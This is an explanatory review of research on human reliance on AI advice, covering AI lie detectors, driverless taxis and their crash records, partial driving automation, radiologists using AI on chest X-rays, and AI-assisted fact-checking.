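Most people think they can spot lies. Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, surveyed two groups of French-speaking students. In the first, 82% of 487 students said they could tell when someone was lying, and 55% put their accuracy at 50% or more. In the second, 77% of 386 said they could, and 63% put their accuracy above 50%. These answers are hard to compare with the 54% accuracy measured in experiments. Students who answered 40% probably didn't mean they do worse than a coin toss, and may have been thinking of the share of lies they notice in everyday life.

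*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants guessed which of three people was telling the truth. On one set of transcripts, they were about 60% sure of their guesses but right only 37% of the time.

This overconfidence may arise partly because people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence also arises because people remember the lies they caught but rarely find out about the ones that fooled them.

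How people rank themselves against others is less clear. In Fernandes and colleagues' second survey, 20% thought they were better than others at detecting lies and 60% thought they were worse, which is the usual pattern for hard tasks. But *Personality, Demographic, and Psychophysiological Correlates of People's Self-Assessed Lying Abilities* cites earlier research in which people thought they were better than average. Fernandes and colleagues note that the earlier scales marked the midpoint as "as good as others", while theirs labelled only the two ends. In *Self and other-perceived deception detection abilities are highly correlated*, Markowitz (2024) found that people's ratings of themselves and of others were correlated, but that neither rating was related to how well people detected lies.

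### Judging statements with an AI's help

Loconte and colleagues asked 373 people to each judge ten written statements about events such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. Half of the statements were lies. Each statement came with a verdict that participants thought was from a lie-detecting AI, but the researchers had made the verdicts up. The verdicts were right 54% of the time for one randomly chosen group and 89% for the other, and each group was aware of its AI's accuracy. Real systems that analyse text have been between 60% and 90% accurate, but they often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of statement.

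The AI and the participants both rated each statement on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), so the AI's verdict also showed its confidence. Participants' answers were further from the better AI's verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. The researchers had expected the opposite. When this AI was very confident that a statement was a lie, participants' answers were on average 26 points closer to "true" than its verdict, compared with 8 points when it leaned only slightly towards a lie.

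Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations. But this way of measuring rejection exaggerates the effect, because the participants' slider started at 0. Someone who always moves it halfway to the AI's verdict will end up 22.5 points away from a verdict of −45 and 2.5 points away from a verdict of −5, despite giving both the same weight. Adding the average gaps to the AI's approximate verdicts shows roughly where participants' answers ended up:

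| AI's verdict | Position on the scale | Average answer with the 54% AI | Average answer with the 89% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | −45 | −6 | −19 |
| Lie, moderately confident | −25 | −3 | −10 |
| Lie, barely leaning | −5 | +1 | +3 |
| Truth, barely leaning | +5 | +11 | +13 |
| Truth, moderately confident | +25 | +14 | +21 |
| Truth, very confident | +45 | +22 | +30 |

People with the better AI became more willing to call a statement a lie as the AI became more confident that it was one, but they were still far from fully adopting its verdict.

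Participants still relied too little on the stronger AI. Given a random true statement and a random lie, the AI alone would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, but participants with its help would do so only 76% of the time. With the weaker AI, the figures were 54% for the AI alone and 57% for participants, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which an algorithm was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

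### Do beliefs about people cause the rejection?

After the task, Loconte and colleagues' participants compared the AI with the average person and with themselves, on a scale where 5 meant equally good and higher numbers favoured the human. People whose AI was 89% accurate rated both the average person and themselves at about 6. People whose AI was 54% accurate gave ratings only 0.6 points higher. Taken literally, the first group's ratings imply that they thought the average person was right more than 89% of the time, but some may instead have doubted the AI's stated accuracy.

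Participants who rated the average person more highly compared with the AI also departed further from its verdicts (correlation 0.29), as did those who rated themselves more highly (correlation 0.34). This is consistent with overrating people leading to underreliance, but the effect could also run the other way. Participants gave their ratings at the end, so someone who had often overruled the AI may have decided, or wanted to believe, that people are better at detecting lies. The researchers describe no feedback on individual statements, so participants could have taken every disagreement as the AI's mistake.

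Other factors could also have affected both the ratings and the departures. The correlations combine the two groups, and people with the weaker AI had good reason to rate it lower and depart further from its verdicts. A general dislike of AI could also lead people to do both. People who think highly of their own ability also tend to think highly of other people's, so we can't tell from the correlations which comparison matters.

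The main results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for these ratings, motivation and familiarity with AI. Beliefs about human accuracy may help explain why some people departed further from the AI's judgments than others, but they don't explain why people departed further when the AI classified a statement as a lie than when it classified one as true. A better test would be to tell a random half of participants that people are right only about 54% of the time. Loconte and colleagues suggest studying whether such information changes trust in the AI.

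### Following a worse AI and rejecting a better one

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether people make the opposite mistake of following an AI that is worse than they are. They gave 545 Americans transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses and chose whether to submit their own guess or the AI's for each transcript, with $3 at stake on one of them.

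The AI's guesses came from a system built on GPT-4. The researchers selected the transcripts to create versions of the AI that were right on one, two or three of the five. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, how accurate their AI was. The table shows how often participants replaced their guess with a different one from the AI, and how this changed their accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Participants' first guesses correct | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
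|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected every version to be right about 60% of the time, so they greatly overrated the weakest one. Following its advice made them less accurate than they had been alone. Participants who knew its accuracy changed their answers less often and did not become less accurate.

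However, the evidence that disclosing the AI's accuracy protected people's own accuracy is weaker than it looks. With the weakest AI, both groups finished at about the same level, 26% when its accuracy was hidden and 25% when it was disclosed. The first group lost five points because it had started at about 31%, while the second had started at about 25%. Neither group had seen the AI yet, so this difference was probably luck. A group that starts with more right answers can also lose more of them by switching. The fall in switching is firmer evidence that disclosure reduces reliance on a bad AI. But this effect may depend on the procedure, because asking people beforehand how well they expected the AI to do also changed how often they switched to the weakest version's answers.

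Participants relied too little on the best AI. They could have got 60% right by copying all its answers, but they got 48% when its accuracy was hidden and 46% when it was disclosed. This shortfall of 12 to 14 percentage points was more than twice what participants lost by following the weakest AI.

These participants judged the AI's accuracy correctly but overrated their own. They were about 60% sure of their own guesses, so an AI with 60% accuracy seemed no better than they were, though it was 23 points more accurate. Telling them its accuracy made little difference because they had already expected about 60%. Disclosing an AI's accuracy can therefore stop people from following an AI that is worse than they are, but people who overrate human judgement may still reject a better one. Loconte and colleagues' participants likewise knew that their AI was 89% accurate and still used it too little.

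### Reluctance to accuse

People might also reject an AI's accusation because they don't want to call someone a liar, which Bond and DePaulo describe as a serious accusation. This reluctance was strong in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), in which von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each about a stranger's weekend plans. Participants earned 50p for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Among those without an AI, only 19% accused the writer of lying, and 46% of judgements were correct.

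Another group automatically saw the verdict of an algorithm that was 67% accurate, and 56% of their judgements were correct. They agreed with 87% of its verdicts of truth but only 40% of its accusations. Most people would have called the statement true without help, which helps explain this large gap. A low opinion of the algorithm would not by itself explain it. If 19% would have accused the writer without help, whichever verdict the algorithm gave, its accusations raised that share by 21 percentage points, while its verdicts of truth lowered it by only 6.

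Loconte and colleagues' results fit this too. When the better AI barely leaned either way, participants' answers averaged about +8. A very confident accusation moved answers about 27 points from that average, and a very confident judgment that the writer was truthful moved them about 22. In both experiments, people seem to have started inclined to believe the writer, without being especially resistant to accusations from an AI.

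Reluctance to accuse can make it reasonable to reject a more accurate AI. Suppose a false accusation is k times as bad as missing a lie. Accusing someone is then worthwhile only if

chance of a lie > k × chance of the truth.

When von Schenk and colleagues' algorithm called a statement a lie, it was right 63% of the time. Someone who knew this should have rejected its accusations if they thought a false accusation was more than 1.7 times as bad as a missed lie (63/37). To justify rejecting accusations from Loconte and colleagues' more accurate AI, they would have to think a false accusation was about eight times as bad (89/11). That would be an unusually strong aversion to false accusations in an experiment where the researchers mentioned no consequences for the writers.

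Beliefs about people still seem to matter to whether someone consults an AI. Two other groups in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment could pay 5p to see the algorithm's verdict, and about 32% did. People were more likely to do so if they rated the algorithm higher compared with the average person (about 6 percentage points per standard deviation) or with themselves (about 5 points). Their opinion of its overall accuracy made no clear difference, and neither did the guilt they expected to feel about a false accusation. This fits the decision rule, in which an AI's accuracy matters only in comparison with a person's.

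Participants who chose to buy a verdict and received it followed 85% of the algorithm's accusations, so reluctance to accuse rarely stopped them. But participants gave their ratings after deciding whether to buy a verdict. In one of the two groups, the researchers withheld every verdict and refunded the fee, so those participants couldn't have based their ratings on how the algorithm judged the statement. They may still have chosen ratings that justified their decision.

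## Self-driving cars and drivers' views of their own safety

Most adults find driving easy, and companies and regulators usually describe a self-driving car's safety by comparing it with the average driver. Driving is therefore a good test of the prediction that, on easy tasks, people overrate themselves relative to others and so rely too little on an AI when they are told how it compares with the average person.

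### Why drivers might reject a safer car

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested this idea in three studies with 4,566 Americans. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, explains the argument with a car that is 10% safer than the average driver, meaning it has nine accidents for every ten that average drivers have. This car would make an average driver safer, but not a much better driver. An average driver who believes they would have only four accidents instead of ten will wrongly turn down any car that would have between four and ten.

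Such mistakes could lead to many deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. That benefit depends on people being willing to use the cars.

Algorithm aversion could also make people reluctant to use self-driving cars. To separate the two explanations, each study asked some participants about a self-driving car and others about a human driver working for a ride service. People who overrate their own driving should demand too much of both, whereas people who are averse to algorithms should demand more of the car than of the human driver.

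### Two national surveys

In the first survey, 1,745 people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. The respondents also said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car, or an Uber or Lyft driver, would have to be before they would accept a ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

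The 66% figure is more plausible than it may seem, because a few bad drivers can raise the average accident rate. Suppose eight drivers have one accident each and two others have 11 each, for a total of 30. If everyone drove like the first eight, there would be only ten accidents, so eight of the ten drivers could truthfully say that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do. The question also didn't let people say they were worse than average.

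The second survey avoided both problems by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. However much drivers differ in safety, only half can be safer than the median driver, so many of these people must have overrated themselves. The researchers had no driving records, so they couldn't tell which people had done so.

People who rated themselves above a given level of safety were less likely to accept a ride in a self-driving car at that level. The table, calculated from Shariff and colleagues' regressions, shows how much lower their odds of accepting were. The first survey expressed safety as the percentage of accidents avoided, and the second as a percentile among drivers.

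| Safety level | First survey, self-driving car | First survey, human driver | Second survey, self-driving car | Second survey, human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% lower | 79% lower | 42% lower | 86% lower |
| 75 | 77% lower | 79% lower | 46% lower | 80% lower |
| 90 | 77% lower | 86% lower | 42% lower | 86% lower |

Shariff and colleagues conclude that people's opinion of their own driving strongly predicts how much safety they demand. In the second survey, though, this opinion predicted the safety they demanded of human drivers much better than the safety they demanded of self-driving cars. Part of the link may come from how people use sliders, since someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both questions.

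People were also less willing to ride with a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety, where the preference reversed. In the second survey, 19 people would have accepted a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, but only one would have accepted a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suggest that some people are excited enough about the technology to overlook its safety record.

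### Lowering drivers' opinions of themselves

The third study tested cause and effect by trying to change what drivers believed about themselves. In May 2018, Shariff and colleagues recruited 1,925 online workers and taught a randomly chosen half that most people think they are better than average. These participants read a definition of the effect and examples involving physical attractiveness, teaching ability and driving safety. The other half received no such lesson.

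Everyone then ranked their own driving safety as a percentile. On the next page, they gave the lowest percentile they would accept from a driver when they were the passenger. A random half of participants answered about a human driver, and the rest answered about a self-driving car.

The lesson lowered people's average ranking of themselves from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also clearly lowered the safety they demanded of human drivers, but had no detectable effect on their demands for self-driving cars. Judging from the published test results, the falls were roughly 8 percentile points for human drivers and 2 for self-driving cars. The true fall for self-driving cars could be as large as 5 points, but the difference between the two falls was statistically significant. Across both halves of the study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers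 and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to properly testing the decision rule. It changed people's beliefs about human performance at random and told them nothing new about the car or the cost of using it. If people simply wanted a car at least as safe as they are, lowering their self-ranking by 12 percentiles should have lowered the level of safety they demanded by about the same amount. Participants also named a minimum level of safety instead of answering yes or no, so the study could detect changes too small to reverse a choice.

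Overrating one's own driving therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people demand so much of self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues similarly write that self-perceptions "may not have a tight causal impact" on these demands, even though the two were correlated in their surveys.

People may instead judge a self-driving car by a fixed standard, such as near perfection, that has little to do with their own driving. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed something similar to explain why students rejected automated aids. People also seem to resent harm from something that is supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants preferred the first, despite its higher total risk. Someone who feels this way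 about cars might prefer to drive themselves, even at a higher risk of crashing, to avoid any risk of the car causing a crash.

But the lesson may have changed participants' answers more than their beliefs. After reading that drivers overrate themselves, participants could easily guess that the researchers expected lower rankings. Some may have given a lower number without believing it, which would explain why their demands of self-driving cars barely changed. The drop in their demands of human drivers is weaker evidence of a real change than it seems, because people who had just ranked themselves at 61 may have chosen a similar number for another person on the same scale.

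The study also tested only one short lesson, which left the average self-ranking well above the middle. The lesson didn't include information about how often participants or other people crash. All the participants' choices were hypothetical, and they made them when hardly anyone had been in a self-driving car and fear of the cars was rising. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association (AAA) polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles.

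### How driverless taxis compare with people

People can now choose a driverless taxi. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week by January 2026, according to Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*.

To compare these taxis with human drivers, researchers need to count crashes and miles the same way for both, which is difficult. American drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and around half of all crashes go unreported. Until 2025, companies running driverless cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so counting every report would make the cars look far worse than they are.

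The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. They always counted a crash in which an airbag went off, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

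This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people driving in the same four cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, although with only 64 crashes the true figure could plausibly be between about 60% and 76%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

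Driverless cars also seem better at avoiding crashes they would cause than crashes others would cause. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people, a reduction of 82%. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less common. The company calculates the human figures in several steps:

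- It takes police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
- It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city.
- It raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people are thought not to report. Without this step, the reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82%.

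It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as these cars, but it would seem twice as dangerous if someone compared its rate with one crash in 200 miles.

Neither comparison is perfect. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars also often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to be injured. But empty seats can't explain the whole difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less common. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

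These figures describe the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, which is a bigger problem for someone deciding whether to ride. A sober and attentive driver is probably safer than that average. Waymo notes that nobody can calculate the crash rate of such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To be safer than Waymo's cars, they would need an injury crash rate below about a fifth of the average driver's. The average also isn't quite the right comparison for people choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one, but there are no public crash rates for taxi drivers.

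These figures make overplacement a less convincing reason to refuse a ride. The median driver in Shariff and colleagues' first survey expected to have 66% fewer accidents than average. A driver who believed this about themselves and knew Waymo's record would consider the car about as safe as their own driving by IIHS's count of crashes, and safer by Waymo's count of injuries.

### Who trusts driverless taxis?

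In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Fear has probably declined slowly since 2018. In early 2025, AAA found that six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one (CollisionWeek, 2025, *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

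Experience might reassure people. In the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. But people who were already comfortable with the idea were probably more likely to take a ride, so the survey doesn't show how much the ride itself changed their minds.

Surveys about trust don't usually ask what people think of human drivers. A survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County in early 2026 comes closer, since it asked about several kinds of transport. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports what share of residents considered each one safe from accidents:

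| Transport | Considered safe from accidents |
|---|---|
| Private vehicle | 27% |
| Metro | 23% |
| Bus | 19% |
| Uber or Lyft with a driver | 12% |
| Driverless taxi | 9% |

Private vehicles were three times as likely as driverless taxis to be considered safe, while the gap between driverless taxis and taxis with a driver could be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if people overrate their own driving but not other people's. It doesn't prove that they do, because people may feel safer in their own car for other reasons, and some may have worried about how other drivers react to a driverless taxi.

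In a YouGov poll of 1,002 Americans, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. Their opinion of their own driving shouldn't affect this choice, since they wouldn't be driving either taxi. They may think taxi drivers are safer than driverless cars, or they may prefer a human driver regardless of safety.

In another poll, reported in CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*, 42% of Americans said they wouldn't use a driverless taxi even if assured that it was 100% safe. Overrating human drivers can't explain the refusals of people who accepted that assurance, because no human driver could be safer. But many respondents probably doubted it, because a promise of perfect safety is hard to believe.

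People may also care about control. In Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, 74% of 8,567 adults surveyed in early 2026 wanted to be able to take over from a self-driving car if something went wrong. This wish makes sense for someone who would handle an emergency better than the car, but it could also lead people to rely on a car that needs more help than they can give.

### Trusting partial automation too much

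The cars most people can buy offer only partial automation. Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that drivers' attention fades because supervising such a system is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

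The US National Transportation Safety Board documented one such case in its 2020 report on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, steered out of its lane and hit a highway barrier at about 71 miles per hour. The driver did not brake or steer away. Investigators concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and named his overreliance on Autopilot as part of the probable cause. They also criticised Tesla for not monitoring drivers' attention effectively.

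The driver had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier before, so he seems to have known about the fault that killed him. Overrating Autopilot therefore can't be the whole explanation. He may have been bored, or have expected to notice in time if the car veered again.

That last possibility would be a mistake about human performance. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and a driver expects to catch 99% of these errors but actually catches 90%. The driver expects to miss one error every million miles but will miss one every 100,000. The driver would underestimate the danger tenfold, even knowing exactly how often the system fails.

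If drivers overrate both how well they drive and how well they supervise a self-driving car, this overconfidence could lead them to refuse a driverless taxi and to rely too much on a car that needs their supervision. Shariff and colleagues' participants judged only how safely they drive, so we can't tell from their answers whether drivers also overrate how well they supervise.

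## Medicine: how radiologists weigh AI and how patients see doctors

Radiologists may misjudge human performance when they compare an AI's opinion with their own, and patients may do so when they compare an AI with a doctor. Radiologists have years of practice reading scans, so we might expect them to know their own abilities better than the online workers in most of the earlier experiments did.

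### Chest X-rays with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reports a study in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and at other times they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

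Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. The AI gave a patient with an abnormality a higher probability than a patient without one 85% of the time, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's probabilities and a radiologist's would have reached 88%.

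Yet seeing the AI's probabilities didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did move toward the AI's probabilities, shrinking the average gap by 18%. The AI worked only from the X-ray, and the radiologists' average error fell by 4% when they also saw the clinical history.

The gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out on average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't make someone less accurate on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

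### Too little weight and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have fluid in their lungs. A radiologist sees a shadow on 200 of the X-rays, and the AI gives a probability of exactly 50% for 56 of them.

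| | With fluid | Without fluid | Chance of fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| AI gives 50% | 28 | 28 | 50% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow and AI gives 50% | 24 | 16 | 60% |

A radiologist who sees a shadow should start at 70% and drop to 60% after learning that the AI gives only 50%. The AI usually gives a higher probability when there is a shadow, so a 50% estimate is a reason to be less sure.

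A radiologist who forgets that the AI's estimate already takes the same shadow into account will count the shadow twice. Among patients in general, the odds of fluid are 1 to 4, and among those to whom the AI gives 50% they are 1 to 1, so the AI's figure seems to multiply the odds by four. The radiologist then multiplies their own odds of 7 to 3 by four and gets 28 to 3, or 90%.

The researchers describe the weights with a formula:

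odds after seeing the AI = (odds from own reading)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b.

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI (b) and 0.88 for their own reading (d). If we round these to 0.25 and 1 for simplicity, the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by the fourth root of 4, about 1.4, instead of by 4.

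| How the radiologist uses the AI's 50% | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% |
| Combines it correctly | 60% |
| Gives it too little weight | 68% |
| Treats it as independent | 90% |
| Makes both errors | 77% |

Radiologists who give the AI too little weight lose some of its help, but their estimates still move in the right direction. Treating the AI as independent of their own reading counts shared information twice, which can move their estimates in the wrong direction and leave them worse off than without it. Radiologists who make both errors go wrong by less than those who only double count, because they give the AI less weight.

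The researchers calculated that double counting would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, access to the AI increased their average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25%, double counting would push them in the right direction without overshooting, and their average error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining assessments, average error rose by 3 points, so the overall effect of AI access was close to zero.

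The radiologists don't appear to have overrated themselves, since they gave their own readings slightly less weight than they deserved. Open distrust of the AI doesn't explain much either. The radiologists had read how its accuracy compared with that of other radiologists and had seen 50 examples of its work, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists misunderstood the AI's probabilities or understood them but combined them badly with their own readings.

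Weak evidence suggests that self-knowledge helps professionals too. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the measures that Caplin and colleagues had used for judging ages from faces to the same 227 radiologists. Across 15 kinds of finding, the radiologists agreed with the specialists 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about half a point more from the AI, which is as large as the average gain. However, the link was no longer statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, and the measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

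Radiologists may use an AI differently once they work with it every day. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers can't tell whether the radiologists learned that the AI was usually right or became too ready to agree with it.

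Even the 30% rejection rate wasn't necessarily too high. In published tests, similar AI systems detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of patients without one. If 15% of the patients scanned had a clot, such a system would flag about 25 patients in every 100, and only 13 of them would have one. Radiologists who rejected 12% of its flags would be relying on it far too much. The hospital's system may be more accurate, but a falling rejection rate doesn't by itself mean that radiologists are using an AI better.

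### Fact-checkers who overrated themselves

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of the X-ray cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, because radiologists gained so little from seeing the AI's probabilities. Two of the same researchers then tested this kind of division on a different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

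Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. Participants would have done better to copy the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, but between those figures they were more accurate than the AI. When it gave exactly 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

The researchers therefore let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, a little under half. They tested this division and several alternatives on new participants, who were told that about 65% of the statements were true.

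| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each statement to either people or the AI, whichever was better at it, and hardly any came from having them consider the same statement together.

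The fact-checkers' main error was overconfidence. Under the formula used for the radiologists, they gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. The researchers estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' view of their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their view of the AI. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

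This fits the hard-easy effect, because the fact-checking was hard. Without the AI, people scored only about 4 points higher than they would have by calling every statement true. Their overconfidence persisted even though they saw the correct answer after each statement. This is some of the clearest evidence that overrating human judgement, in this case one's own, leads people to rely too little on AI in a difficult task. But the 1.7 points come from a statistical model, and the researchers didn't try to lower anyone's confidence.

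Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs tend to overrate themselves and be more open to advice. That would explain the contrast, but the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the feedback participants received. In an interview published as *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring proposes training people to combine probabilities, or training AI to look for information that people aren't already using. The second idea would reduce double counting without radiologists having to change how they reason.

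As AI improves, there is less to gain from dividing the work between people and AI. In an August 2026 update, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. They estimate that giving people the 14% of statements the model was least sure about would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. This assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

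### Patients who think they understand doctors

Patients rarely know how often doctors or medical AI systems are right. They may instead judge them by how well they think they understand each one. Two research teams found that people overestimate how well they understand human experts.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments with about 400 people each. Each participant considered either a human or an algorithm doing the same job, and rated how well they understood how the job was done, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them, chosen at random, first had to explain the process in detail. Psychologists use this request to expose the *illusion of explanatory depth*, because people who try to explain something often find that they understand it less well than they thought.

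| Task | Human, rated at once | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated at once | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants' video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding without first trying to explain the process rated it 1.5 points higher for a radiologist than for an algorithm. Among those who had tried to explain the process, the gap was only 0.3 points. Trying to explain lowered ratings for both, but much more for the radiologist.

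Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume that another person does it in much the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 in the second. The two groups rated their understanding of an algorithm almost identically, at 3.96 and 3.99.

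That experiment randomly varied how easy a human decision-maker seemed to understand, without affecting the algorithm. Such a change could influence which one people choose, but the researchers didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the judge was or which of the two they preferred.

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) comes closer to measuring reliance. In five experiments, 2,699 people considered either a doctor or an algorithm that checks skin for cancer. Asking people to explain the process lowered their sense of understanding it by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for the doctor and 0.2 for the algorithm.

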